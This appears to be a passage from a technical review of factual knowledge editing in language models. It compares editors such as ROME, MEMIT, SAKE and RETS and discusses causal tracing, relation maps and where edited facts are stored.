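| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 80 | 28 | 45 | 64 | 32 | 50 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 | 50 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 98 | 18 | 3 | 79 | 41 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 47 | 13 | 24 | 63 | 48 | 39 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEGA | 82 | 7 | 25 | 64 | 33 | 42 |

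The activation edits have the best averages on GPT-2 XL, but the weight edits do on Llama 2. The activation edits handle indirect questions better on both models, but SAKE correctly answers fewer than half of the direct questions about the edited facts. Scialanga and colleagues did not report accuracy on direct questions for RippleEdits.

In Scialanga and colleagues' own test on 885 edits, SAKE beat both weight edits on all four kinds of related question and on both models. On Llama 2, for example, it correctly answered 44 percent of onward questions, compared with 28 percent for ROME. The two studies' results may differ because of the training sentences. For RippleEdits, SAKE also fits its map to sentences about the consequences of the edit, such as "The son of the US president is" for an edit that changes the president. Scialanga and colleagues used about 50 such sentences per edit for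 Llama 2, while Cao and colleagues used 10 for MEGA and do not report using more for SAKE.

The training sentences include consequences of the edit, so a model that scores well on questions that build on the new fact may have been trained on the answers, or on very similar ones, rather than working them out from that fact.

Scialanga and colleagues tried to help MEMIT in the same way by inserting 10 consequences along with each edit, but on GPT-2 XL this version did worse than ROME on every kind of question. They conclude that optimizing for several consequences about the same subject harms the model. A likely reason is that many of the consequences share the subject's key but need different values, so MEMIT can only fit a compromise between them. SAKE avoids this problem because it works on the final state, which already depends on the whole question.

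The related-question scores may also cover different edits for different methods. One version of MEGA on GPT-2 XL succeeded on only 1.7 percent of the edited questions, or two of 120, but scored 100 percent on other names for the subject. This would make sense if the test counts only edits that worked on the original question, as Cohen and colleagues do. In that case, SAKE's scores on GPT-2 XL describe about 54 edits and ROME's about 115, and part of SAKE's lead on onward questions could come from an easier set of edits.

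None of these edits reliably preserves other facts about the same subject. In the larger study, SAKE preserved 57 to 58 percent of them, compared with 30 to 39 percent for ROME. A question about Prince's mother resembles the sentences about his sibling, so a detector based on distance can easily accept it as a match. In the smaller study, ROME scored higher on this measure than both activation edits on Llama 2.

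REACT's classifier deals with part of the problem. EVOKE includes prompts such as "Houston is located in" after an edit to Houston's twin city. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new object's probability on these prompts averaged 60 percent after MEMIT edits and zero after REACT edits. But the correct answer averaged only 30 percent with REACT, compared with 56 percent with GRACE, whose edits rarely affect such prompts. Zhong and colleagues describe REACT's moderate probabilities as deliberate caution, but the lower figure looks more like damage to a fact that the edit should have left unchanged.

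Weight edits do have one advantage in Zhao and Wu's results. On MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that chain several facts together, Qwen3-8B answered 69.0 percent correctly when the prompt included notes with the updated facts. Adding steering vectors that favor the notes barely changed the score, to 69.3. Adding the weight edits raised it to 76.8, although the weight edits alone reached only 5.5. Apparently, once the model has identified an intermediate subject, it uses the edited weights to retrieve the fact about it. The steering vectors can't help with that step because they contain no facts. The full method also steers the model away from notes that seem irrelevant, and this lowered the score to 62.2. In a chained question, the note about the intermediate subject looks irrelevant because the question never mentions that subject by name.

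## Which layers and tokens each edit works at

ROME, REMEDI and edits along a relation map change the model at the last subject token, while SAKE changes it at the end of the prompt. Experiments that vary the location of an intervention show where edits work and how much the best location for an edit reveals about where the model stores a fact.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses three runs of a model to measure how much a single hidden state contributes to a correct answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model first processes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its value from the first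 run. If this raised the probability to 0.462, that state would have recovered half of the loss.

Meng and colleagues developed the method for the ROME paper and applied it to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues call the middle layers at the last subject token the early site. They also found a late site in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is expected because the model predicts the next word from there.

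They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. In a further test, they restored a state at the last subject token but kept that token's later MLP outputs at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Holding attention outputs fixed produced no such pattern. The MLPs in between therefore seem necessary to turn a recognized name into information that leads to "Seattle". This is evidence that MLPs contribute facts about the subject, but it doesn't identify a single layer where a given fact is stored.

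Meng and colleagues conjecture that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. To test their account, they applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to paraphrases best at the 18th layer, which is within the early site. They take this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts. But the tracing and editing results are both averages over many facts, so their agreement doesn't show that a fact with an unusually late tracing peak is easier to edit in a late layer.

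### From the subject to the end of the prompt

Causal tracing finds important states at two tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva and others, 2023) explains how information gets from one to the other, attributing the enrichment of the subject's state mostly to MLPs and the retrieval of the fact mostly to attention. Summarizing this process, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) places the enrichment in the early and middle layers and the retrieval at the last token of the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues, also citing Geva, add that particular attention heads seem to specialize in particular relations.

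The evidence for the retrieval step comes from attention knockout. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If a researcher sets the score for "Davis" to minus infinity, its weight becomes zero, and the head can no longer move information from "Davis" to the later token. If the probability of "trumpet" then falls, this shows that the model was using that connection at that layer.

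Knockout gives evidence about how the unedited model reads out a fact, because it removes a route the model already uses and adds no new answer. It doesn't show which weights supplied "trumpet".

### Tracing and the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a given fact predicts at which layers an edit to it will succeed. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP outputs, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token. They then applied ROME separately at nine layers between the first and the last. They number layers from 1, so ROME's usual layer 5 in GPT-J is their layer 6.

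The paper's main score is the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects.

Tracing effects did not predict edit success. At layer 6 the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, tracing effects peaked outside the layers that MEMIT changes (4 to 9), for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still edited these facts successfully.

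Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer and the tracing effect explain. The table gives the explained share of the variance, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

| Edit and score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, editing prompt | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
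| ROME, neighbors | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| ROME, erasing the old fact | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Fine-tuning five layers, Fact Forcing | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The result in the first row is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so the 0.947 for layer probably comes mostly from the failures at the last layer. Nearly all the other edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The paraphrase scores are a better test because they vary more for reasons other than the layer. Tracing still explains only another 2.4 percent of the variance in those scores, so the conclusion holds.

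Tracing was not much more useful for other kinds of edit. Hase and colleagues tried erasing the old fact, strengthening it, and changing the answer to whatever the model gives for a noisy subject. In a fourth variant, Fact Forcing, they kept the noise on the subject's name but trained the weights to produce the true object, which closely imitates tracing. This variant showed the strongest link, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percent. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either. The results were similar on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and when they set states to zero instead of adding noise.

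Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others, and write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture about the middle layers, so the results are stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a layer than against that conjecture. Both papers cite a 2021 study by Zhao and others on reordering layers. Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing the order of layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which makes successful overriding surprising. They could both be right if only swaps between distant layers do harm.

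Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which hidden states carry information about the answer, while editing shows where changing the weights can change that answer. An edit's success at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the old fact. Tracing did help identify a good token, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, but the researchers did not test the choice of token for individual facts.

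The best layer also depends on what the researcher wants to preserve. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write descriptions of each subject, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability of those descriptions. By this measure, edits to later layers did less damage, which is mostly the reverse of the trend for the other scores.

### Where a relation map stops working

A relation map takes as input the subject's state at a chosen layer. Hernandez and colleagues estimated maps from different layers of GPT-J. For the relation between athletes and their sports, the maps were faithful from about layer 7 to layer 17 and sharply less faithful after that.

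The poor results in early layers fit the enrichment account. Maps computed from the subject's initial token vector, before any layer had processed it, were also much less faithful than maps from a suitable later layer. But this comparison alone is weak evidence of where facts are stored, because the initial vector for "Davis" contains no information about "Miles".

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a "mode switch" causes the drop after layer 17. A hidden state has to represent the current word and also help predict the next one, and in later layers the model may erase facts about the subject to make room for the prediction. They tested this with prompts that leave out the relation, such as "LeBron James basketball Roger Federer tennis Lionel Messi", so that the sport comes immediately after the name. With these prompts, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers.

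That result fits the hypothesis but supports it less than it seems to, because the last subject token in the shortened prompt is also the last token of the prompt. Its state gradually becomes the state from which the model predicts the sport. By the final layer the two states are the same, so the map has nothing left to compute.

The drop in the ordinary prompt may also have a simpler explanation. Once attention has copied the relevant information from "Messi", changes at that token in later layers hardly affect the prediction. The entries of the Jacobian then approach zero, so the map gives nearly the same answer for every athlete, even if the state at "Messi" still contains the sport. The layer profile is therefore better evidence of when the model stops reading from that token than of when it erases the fact.

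Edits along the map stop working at even earlier layers than the map's predictions do. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that leakage is the cause. An edit after layer 15 leaves the states at "Davis" in layers 1 to 14 unchanged, and attention may already have carried "trumpet" from them to later tokens. The later the edit, the more of the old information has already reached those tokens. In their graphs, success also fell at similar layers when they inserted Cat Stevens's complete state, so the relation map isn't the main problem. They did not test the leakage explanation directly. Chanin and colleagues edit every layer, which should prevent most leakage, but they also changed other parts of the method, so their success rates don't isolate the effect of editing every layer.

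ROME works across a much wider range of layers in the same model. It still worked on the editing prompt at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J, where a map for sports is no longer faithful. One likely reason is that ROME optimizes the vector for one answer and can make it very large, so even a weak remaining connection to later tokens may be enough. An edit along a relation map is meant only to reproduce the difference between two ordinary subjects, so its failure in a late layer is better evidence of how the model normally reads out facts than ROME's success there.

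### Three methods on Mamba and Pythia

Sen Sharma and colleagues applied tracing, ROME and relation maps to the same two models, Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, whereas most of these comparisons combine results from different papers. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention or MLPs and carries information from earlier tokens forward in a running state. Each Mamba block has three large matrices that ROME could edit. One feeds the part that brings in information from earlier tokens, another feeds a gate that scales the result, and the third, the output matrix, adds the scaled result to the hidden state.

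"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" traces facts by replacing the subject with another one, for example Michael Jordan with Pelé, and then restoring states from the original run. Replacing the subject keeps the input closer to ordinary text than adding noise does. Over 400 facts, restored states had strong effects at the same two sites as in a transformer, an early site at the last subject token up to layer 46 and a late site at the end of the prompt in the layers after that. The part of the Mamba block that brings in information from earlier tokens mattered mainly at the late site, like attention in a transformer. In the transformer Pythia, MLPs have strong effects only at the early site, but no component of Mamba showed this pattern.

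Sen Sharma and colleagues found, on the first 2,000 CounterFact records, that ROME could insert facts by changing any of the three matrices over a range of early and middle layers. The output matrix worked best, and edits to the gate matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers. Two versions of tracing can suggest different components to edit. In the first, the gate's effects were weak but concentrated at the last subject token, which might have suggested editing the gate matrix. The second, which blocked each component's contribution, had pointed to the output matrix.

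These edits also weaken the argument that ROME's success shows MLPs store facts, because the same algebra works on the output matrix of Mamba, which has no MLPs.

Relation maps gave similar results in Mamba and Pythia. With five example facts per map, faithfulness exceeded 50 percent for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. As in GPT-J, the maps did poorly on relations with many possible answers. Some relations therefore have a simple form of readout even in a model without attention.

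The methods give the most consistent results on which layers Mamba uses to move information out of the subject. Sen Sharma and colleagues could not copy attention knockout exactly, because Mamba mixes neighboring tokens in a way that makes a single route hard to block. They instead replaced a token's input to the mixing step with an average vector, which blocks its information from reaching any later token. Over 700 facts, blocking the subject lowered the probability of the correct object most in the early layers, where the model assembles the name, and in layers 43 to 48. The later range includes the point where the tracing effects move to the end of the prompt. ROME's paraphrase scores for the gate and output matrices also drop after about layer 43.

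This timing is evidence about when the model reads out the subject's information, since an edit at the subject generalizes poorly once the model has passed that information on. If the leakage explanation is right, activation edits should show a similar pattern. But the study doesn't compare the two kinds of edit directly. It tests ROME on CounterFact and the relation maps on the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, with different measures of success.

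Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the last subject token matters in both architectures because both process text from beginning to end and can first recognize the whole subject at that token. If so, the early site results mainly from word order and should appear in other models that process text this way, however they store facts.

### Moving the weight edit to the relation

ROME's key at "Davis" does not depend on the relation, so editing the fact about his instrument can also change the model's answer about his birthplace. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moves the weight edit to the last relation token, which in the paper's prompts is also the last token of the prompt. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", it edits at "is", where the key can depend on both the subject and the relation.

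They chose this position after running a version of causal tracing that adds noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average across layers, while no other position recovered more than 0.06. The effect was much smaller in Llama 2, at 0.06 points for the last relation token and at most 0.02 elsewhere. Because this token is also the last one in the prompt, the effect may largely be the already known late site.

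Liu and colleagues also converted the hidden states at this token into rankings of words and counted how many of the top 50 were suitable answers for the relation, such as names of countries for citizenship. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose until about layer 36 of 48. Blocking the MLPs at the last token reduced it much more than blocking attention did. They conclude that the model gathers suitable answers at this token and then selects the right one. These results come from the unedited model and suggest a larger role for MLPs in readout than Geva and others describe. Both accounts can be true, because the measure counts every suitable answer, not just the correct one. MLPs could supply the candidates while attention brings the information needed to select "French".

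Their editor, RETS, changes layer 36 in GPT-2 XL and layer 18 in GPT-J. With ROME's formula alone, an edit at "is" would also affect other people's mother tongues, because their prompts end in the same way. RETS therefore collects keys $K_r$ from prompts with other subjects and adds them to the keys that the update should preserve. The share of the change that reaches another key $k$ becomes

$$\frac{\big((C + K_rK_r^T)^{-1}k^*\big)\cdot k}{\big((C + K_rK_r^T)^{-1}k^*\big)\cdot k^*}$$

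In the earlier example with $k^* = (1, 0)$, $k = (0.8,\ 0.6)$ and $C$ equal to the identity matrix, the neighbor received 80 percent of the change. If $K_r$ contains the neighbor's key once, the neighbor receives 59 percent.

To test the edits, Liu and colleagues added questions to CounterFact about other facts concerning the edited subject. They used only questions that the unedited model answers correctly, so it scores 100. All the edits in the table have an efficacy of 100 percent or just below:

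| Model and edit | Paraphrases | Neighbors | Other facts about the subject | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 622.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 | 577.4 | 32.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without $K_r$ | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 | 626.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 | 620.5 | 42.7 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 542.4 | 29.2 |
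| GPT-J, RETS without $K_r$ | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 | 618.1 | 34.9 |

After a ROME edit, the model still ranks the correct answer above the new object on fewer than half of the other questions about the subject, which is consistent with ROME's poor results on RippleEdits. RETS scores roughly 35 points higher on these questions but about 25 points lower on paraphrases. Both differences make sense if the key at the last relation token depends on the wording. A question about Darrieux's birthplace produces a different key from the original question about her mother tongue, and rewording the original question also changes the key, but less.

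The new facts also stop appearing in free text. Consistency scores after RETS are slightly lower than the unedited models' 34.7 and 29.7, so the generated text is no more like writing about the new object than it was before the edit. Fluency also falls sharply, but only when the update includes $K_r$, so the drop comes from the protection for other subjects and not from the new position alone.

Liu and colleagues describe RETS as the most balanced editor overall. Its average score across efficacy, paraphrases, neighbors and other facts is 79.7 on GPT-2 XL, compared with 78.4 for ROME. On GPT-J, however, ROME scores higher, at 81.7 compared with 80.7 for RETS.

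They also present the edits as support for their account of how the model recalls facts, but the results of Hase and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about that inference. ROME changes the same answers from the subject's name, and both editors reach nearly perfect efficacy. The differences between the editors come largely from what the key at each token can distinguish, so they are weak evidence about which of the two places stored the fact.

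## What relation maps and edited models look like inside

An edit along a relation map may change other answers about the subject if other relations depend on the same directions in the subject's hidden state. How selective an edit can be therefore depends on what the map extracts from the unedited model.

### Using one relation's map on another relation's subjects

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* tests this by cross-evaluation. The researchers apply the map for one relation to the subjects of another and count how often it gives the correct object for the second relation. If each map captured only its own relation, it would score high only on that relation's subjects.

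Most maps for GPT-J score best on their own relation, but several score above 70 percent on a different one. To study these overlaps, the researchers added relations meant to share properties, bringing the total to 79. The high scores then formed blocks. The maps for a landmark's country and a city's country work on each other's subjects, as do the maps for antonyms of adjectives and of nouns. Scores between unrelated blocks were zero. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as the country connected with a subject, and does not encode a distinct relation.

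Some of the overlaps have little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because "largest" begins with the same token as "large". Another block contains theorems named after mathematicians and chips made by companies, where the map seems to copy part of the subject's name.

The conclusion is also stronger than the evidence in other ways. The paper describes the table for the original 47 relations as nearly diagonal, so the blocks come largely from relations chosen to overlap. The maps for three gender relations score about 65 percent on one another, but a map that always gave the more common of the two possible answers would score at least 50 percent. The researchers also trained their maps on the correct objects instead of computing them from Jacobians, so the maps show what information the subject's state contains but not whether GPT-J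 uses it.

The same paper compresses all the maps into one small network. The 47 matrices have 788 million entries, and a network with fewer than a million parameters gave the correct objects more often than the Jacobian maps did. This comparison favors the network because it was trained on the correct objects. On new subjects from the larger dataset, the networks averaged 42 percent, compared with 30 percent for always giving a relation's most common object. For whole relations left out of training, the network produced useful maps only if it had been trained on a relation with nearly the same meaning.

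### Predicting faithfulness from the subject

Rohweder and colleagues also argue that linearity depends less on the relation than it seems to. Their entity lens estimates what a model associates with a subject before the prompt names any relation. They use the prompt "{} is known for" and compute the model's Jacobian $J_i$ at several reference subjects of the same type. With $\mathbf{s}_e$ for the state of the subject they want to read and $\mathbf{s}_i$ for a reference subject, the lens is

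$$\text{CEL}(e) = \text{mean}_i\,\big[J_i(\mathbf{s}_e - \mathbf{s}_i)\big]$$

The model's output matrix turns the result into a ranking of words. For Russia, with Spain and Italy as references, the top words should include ones like "vodka" and "Kremlin". The researchers then find the rank of the model's answer to a question about the subject, such as its capital, and take the median over a relation's subjects. This score is the measure mentioned earlier that correlates with faithfulness at 0.74 on Olmo 3. The correlation was 0.78 after controlling for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's token is.

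They argue that a relation is more linear the more readily the subject evokes the answer. To test this, they had the model write freely about each subject. The correct country appeared in 96 percent of cases for cities, while the correct father appeared in 11 percent for people.

Across seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. It was lowest on GPT-J, the model used for most of the editing results. On GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the simpler method of applying the output matrix directly to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the lens. The lens also predicts poorly which facts within a relation a map will get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues call their main result correlational because it does not show that the map uses the same information as the lens.

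They trace some of the failures to ambiguous names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top word is the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on digital whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gives words about machining, where CNC stands for computerized numerical control. An edit to such a subject may start from a state that represents something else.

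The two studies differ on whether a complete map is specific to its relation. When Rohweder and colleagues swapped the subject terms of the capital and largest-city maps, the constant seemed to specify the relation. They got similar results for athletes. The playing-position map was right for 19 of 24 athletes with its own subject term and for 21 with the subject term from the sports map.

Both results make sense given what each study swapped. Many of the interchangeable maps in the cross-evaluation return the same kind of object for different kinds of subject, so their constants can all favor country names. The maps for capitals and largest cities return different answers for the same subject, so they need different constants. In both cases the relations may share a matrix, which is the only part of the map that an edit uses.

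### Selective edits in a small model

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give evidence that edits of this kind can be selective. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects and up to 16 relations, with objects assigned to subjects at random in each relation. They prove that such a model can store all of a subject's objects as a sum of vectors in the subject's embedding, so the MLP only has to select the part for the relation in the prompt. The required embedding dimension is proportional to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects.

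To find out whether training produces this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation from the subject's vector to the object's vector. They inverted the map to find the smallest change to the subject's vector that would swap one object for another. Hernandez and colleagues used almost the same edit, but Ravfogel and colleagues also checked whether it changed the model's answers about the subject's other facts. In models with enough dimensions, the edited answer changed and the other answers mostly stayed the same. As in GPT-J, a low-rank inverse worked better than the full one.

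The MLP was then frozen and given new subject vectors, built to encode a new set of random facts. It recalled many of these facts correctly without further training, so it had learned to select facts from the vectors rather than store particular ones.

Because the facts are random, no two relations in this experiment share a property. In real data, a person's country helps predict their native language, so edits to pretrained models are probably less selective. The small models also confused relations when they had too few dimensions. In 78 to 84 percent of their errors, they gave the correct answer for the same subject but a different relation.

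Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linear structure in five pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained an affine map from the last subject token's state to the output matrix's row for the object's first token, then tested it on new subjects. They checked the results on T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, with only the facts each model knew. For the three models tested on T-REx, the maps ranked the correct token first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common answer. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through the network.

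They present this as linear encoding where Hernandez and colleagues had reported none, at least for rows of the output matrix. In their main text, Hernandez and colleagues instead claim that particular relations, such as a company's chief executive, have no good linear approximation. The T-REx scores combine many relations, so they don't show that those relations are linear.

The methods also measure different things. Like the trained maps in the cross-evaluation, these maps show what the subject's state contains, not how the model uses it. The state could encode the answer linearly even if later layers process it nonlinearly. An edit's success depends on how those layers respond, so the trained maps don't tell us whether edits to chief executives would work better than they did in GPT-J.

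### How to test whether a shared map spreads an edit

In the cross-evaluation, the maps for the outside and inside colors of fruit each score about 30 percent on their own relation and roughly the same on the other's. If the two maps respond to the same directions, an edit that changes a watermelon's outside color from green to yellow may also change its inside color to yellow. Similarly, an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English could also change her birthplace to England, although the new fact doesn't imply that.

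A direct test would compute $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ from one map, apply the edit, and ask the model about the subject's other attributes. If the edit spreads because relations share a matrix, answers should change most for relations whose maps can replace the one used for the edit. Random vectors of the same length would show how much damage any change of that size does, and the source subject's complete state would again serve as a comparison. None of these studies ran this test on a pretrained model. The results could also be compared with ROME, whose edits change more than half of the answers about the subject's other attributes in some tests.

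The test would also have to distinguish damage from changes that reasonably follow from the edit. If an edit changes the Louvre's location from France to Italy, the model's answer about the language spoken around it should change too, and a shared map might make that change more reliably than ROME does.

### Reading a true answer behind a false one

Hernandez and colleagues also use relation maps to read hidden states without editing them. Their attribute lens applies a map to any hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ and passes the result to the output matrix, which gives a distribution over objects for the chosen relation. When GPT-J processes "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for the sport he played gives basketball and the lens for the university he attended gives Princeton, though the prompt mentions neither.

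They tested the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J give a false answer. One kind states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then begins the sentence a third time. The other states the falsehood once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". They used 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that the model gets right without the distraction, and applied the lens to the last mention of the subject:

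| Prompt and method | True object ranked first (%) | True object in the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, model's prediction | 2 | 41 |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | 54 | 71 |
| Instruction to repeat, model's prediction | 3 | 25 |
| Instruction to repeat, attribute lens | 63 | 78 |

The lens does about as well here as the maps do on ordinary prompts, where their faithfulness averages 59 percent across relations. The false statement therefore seems to leave the state at "England" largely intact, and the model probably copies "Oslo" from the earlier text. A subject's state can contain one answer while the model gives another. This could also happen after an edit, if the old fact is still present and the new one outweighs it.

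### One mask for many weight edits

Holmov and colleagues conclude that this is what happens in ROME and MEMIT. Their method searches for weights that many different edits have in common. If $\hat{W}$ is an edited matrix, they multiply it entry by entry with a mask $K$ made of zeros and ones:

$$\hat{W} \odot K$$

A zero in the mask removes the corresponding weight. For ROME, a single mask is trained on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix. The loss rewards the mask for making the old object more probable than the new one and for keeping the model's output close to the unedited model's. It also penalizes the mask for removing more than 10 percent of the weights.

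The table shows results for edits not used in training. Each combination of editor and model has its own trained mask, and the MEMIT masks cover only one of the edited layers.

| Editor and model | Weights removed (%) | Old object preferred again (%) | Original top prediction restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
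| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

The abstract's claim that the mask reverses over 70 percent of unseen edits holds for four of the six combinations. The ROME masks also worked on ten relations absent from training, reversing 77 percent of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59 percent on Llama. Different edits therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights.

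It is less clear that this shows suppression. ROME's update makes the edited layer return $v^*$ instead of the old value $Wk^*$, so in that sense it overwrites what this layer supplies. But $\hat{W}$ is the sum of the old matrix and the update, so anything that disrupts the update can let the old value return. A reversal can succeed whether the old answer comes back from this layer or was present in other layers all along.

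The mask also does more than undo the update. It sets weights to zero instead of restoring their original values, and only 18 percent of those weights are among the ones ROME changed most. It may partly work by pushing the layer's output in a direction that counteracts most edits. Because the mask was trained to produce the old object, the result shows that a small change can bring the old answer back, but not that the edited model was still retrieving it.

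In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. However, more than a third of the edits still worked, and they report no comparison with a random mask of the same size.

### Where the new answer gets its support

Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each layer adds to the answer's score before the softmax. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP that ROME edits added 4.55 to the new object's score, compared with 0.13 for the original object in the unedited model. Later attention layers then contributed much more, and the mask removed most of this increase. The researchers call this effect overattention and think it is how edits succeed.

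But attention's contribution can grow even when the attention weight on the subject does not. If the weight for "Davis" stays at 0.2 while the vector there becomes five times as large, the contribution also becomes five times as large. Telling whether the weight or the vector has grown requires measuring the attention weights. Holmov and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects, though that study treats them as a cause of side effects.

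Cao and colleagues carried out a similar analysis to choose the layers for MEGA. They define the contribution of an attention or MLP output $c$ to a word $y$ as the change in the word's log-probability when the model adds $c$ to the hidden state $h$ at the end of the prompt:

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

They compute this for every layer before and after an edit and take the difference, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE. In successful edits, the attention layers from the middle of the network onward provided most of the support for the new object. Attention and MLPs together lowered the probability of the old object in the middle layers. MLPs did little to promote the new object in GPT-2 XL but gave it modest support in Llama 2.

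The two studies disagree about the role of MLPs after an edit. Holmov and colleagues report that MLPs after the edited layer continue to process the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the MLPs edited by MEMIT supported the old object slightly more than before the edit. Cao and colleagues find that MLPs help suppress the original fact.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Suppose only two answers are possible, and "trumpet" scores 2 and "guitar" scores 0. If a component adds 4 to the score for "guitar", the log-probability of "trumpet" falls by 2, although its own score has not changed. A component that seems to suppress an answer in a measure based on log-probabilities may therefore only be promoting a competitor. The studies also differ in that Holmov and colleagues inserted 1,000 MEMIT edits at once, while Cao and colleagues made them one at a time.

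We should also expect attention to promote the new object, because ROME and MEMIT put the new information at the subject's name, and in a transformer only attention can carry it from there to the end of the prompt. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern for IKE, which changes only the prompt, so the pattern doesn't show whether a weight edit erased the old fact.

Cao and colleagues describe their attribution method as purely observational, but they also steered the layers it identified, and the edits worked well. This shows that changing those layers can alter the answer, but not that the same layers caused the new answer in a model edited with ROME. Blocking attention from "Davis" to the end of the prompt in the later layers of the edited model could test this. If "trumpet" returned, the model would still have another route to the old fact. If neither instrument became likely, both answers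 probably depended on the blocked connection.

### Reading an edited model with a relation map

Researchers could test the suppression account more directly with the attribute lens. They would use ROME to make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, then apply the relation map for instruments to the state at "Davis" in a layer above the edited one. A limited search found no study that applies the attribute lens to a ROME-edited model.

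"Guitar" could rank first whether or not the state still contained information about the trumpet, so the top word alone would not be enough. Comparing the score of "trumpet" with the scores of instruments unrelated to the edit, such as the piano, would be a better measure. If "trumpet" led "piano" by as much as before the edit, the state would still contain the old information. If the lead disappeared, the edit would have removed that information from the subject's state, or at least from the part that the map uses.

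A relation map approximates the model near ordinary subjects, but ROME's vector may be large enough to move the edited state far outside that range. Layer normalization could also shrink the rest of the state when the added vector is very large, which would weaken the old fact without erasing it. The researcher would therefore have to re-estimate the map from Jacobians of the edited model and check that it still predicts that model's answers.

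The same test would reveal little about an edit along a relation map if it used the map that produced the edit. That edit is designed to move the map's output towards "guitar", so the map should output "guitar" afterwards whatever happens in the model. An independent check would need a map for another relation or a probe trained on separate data.
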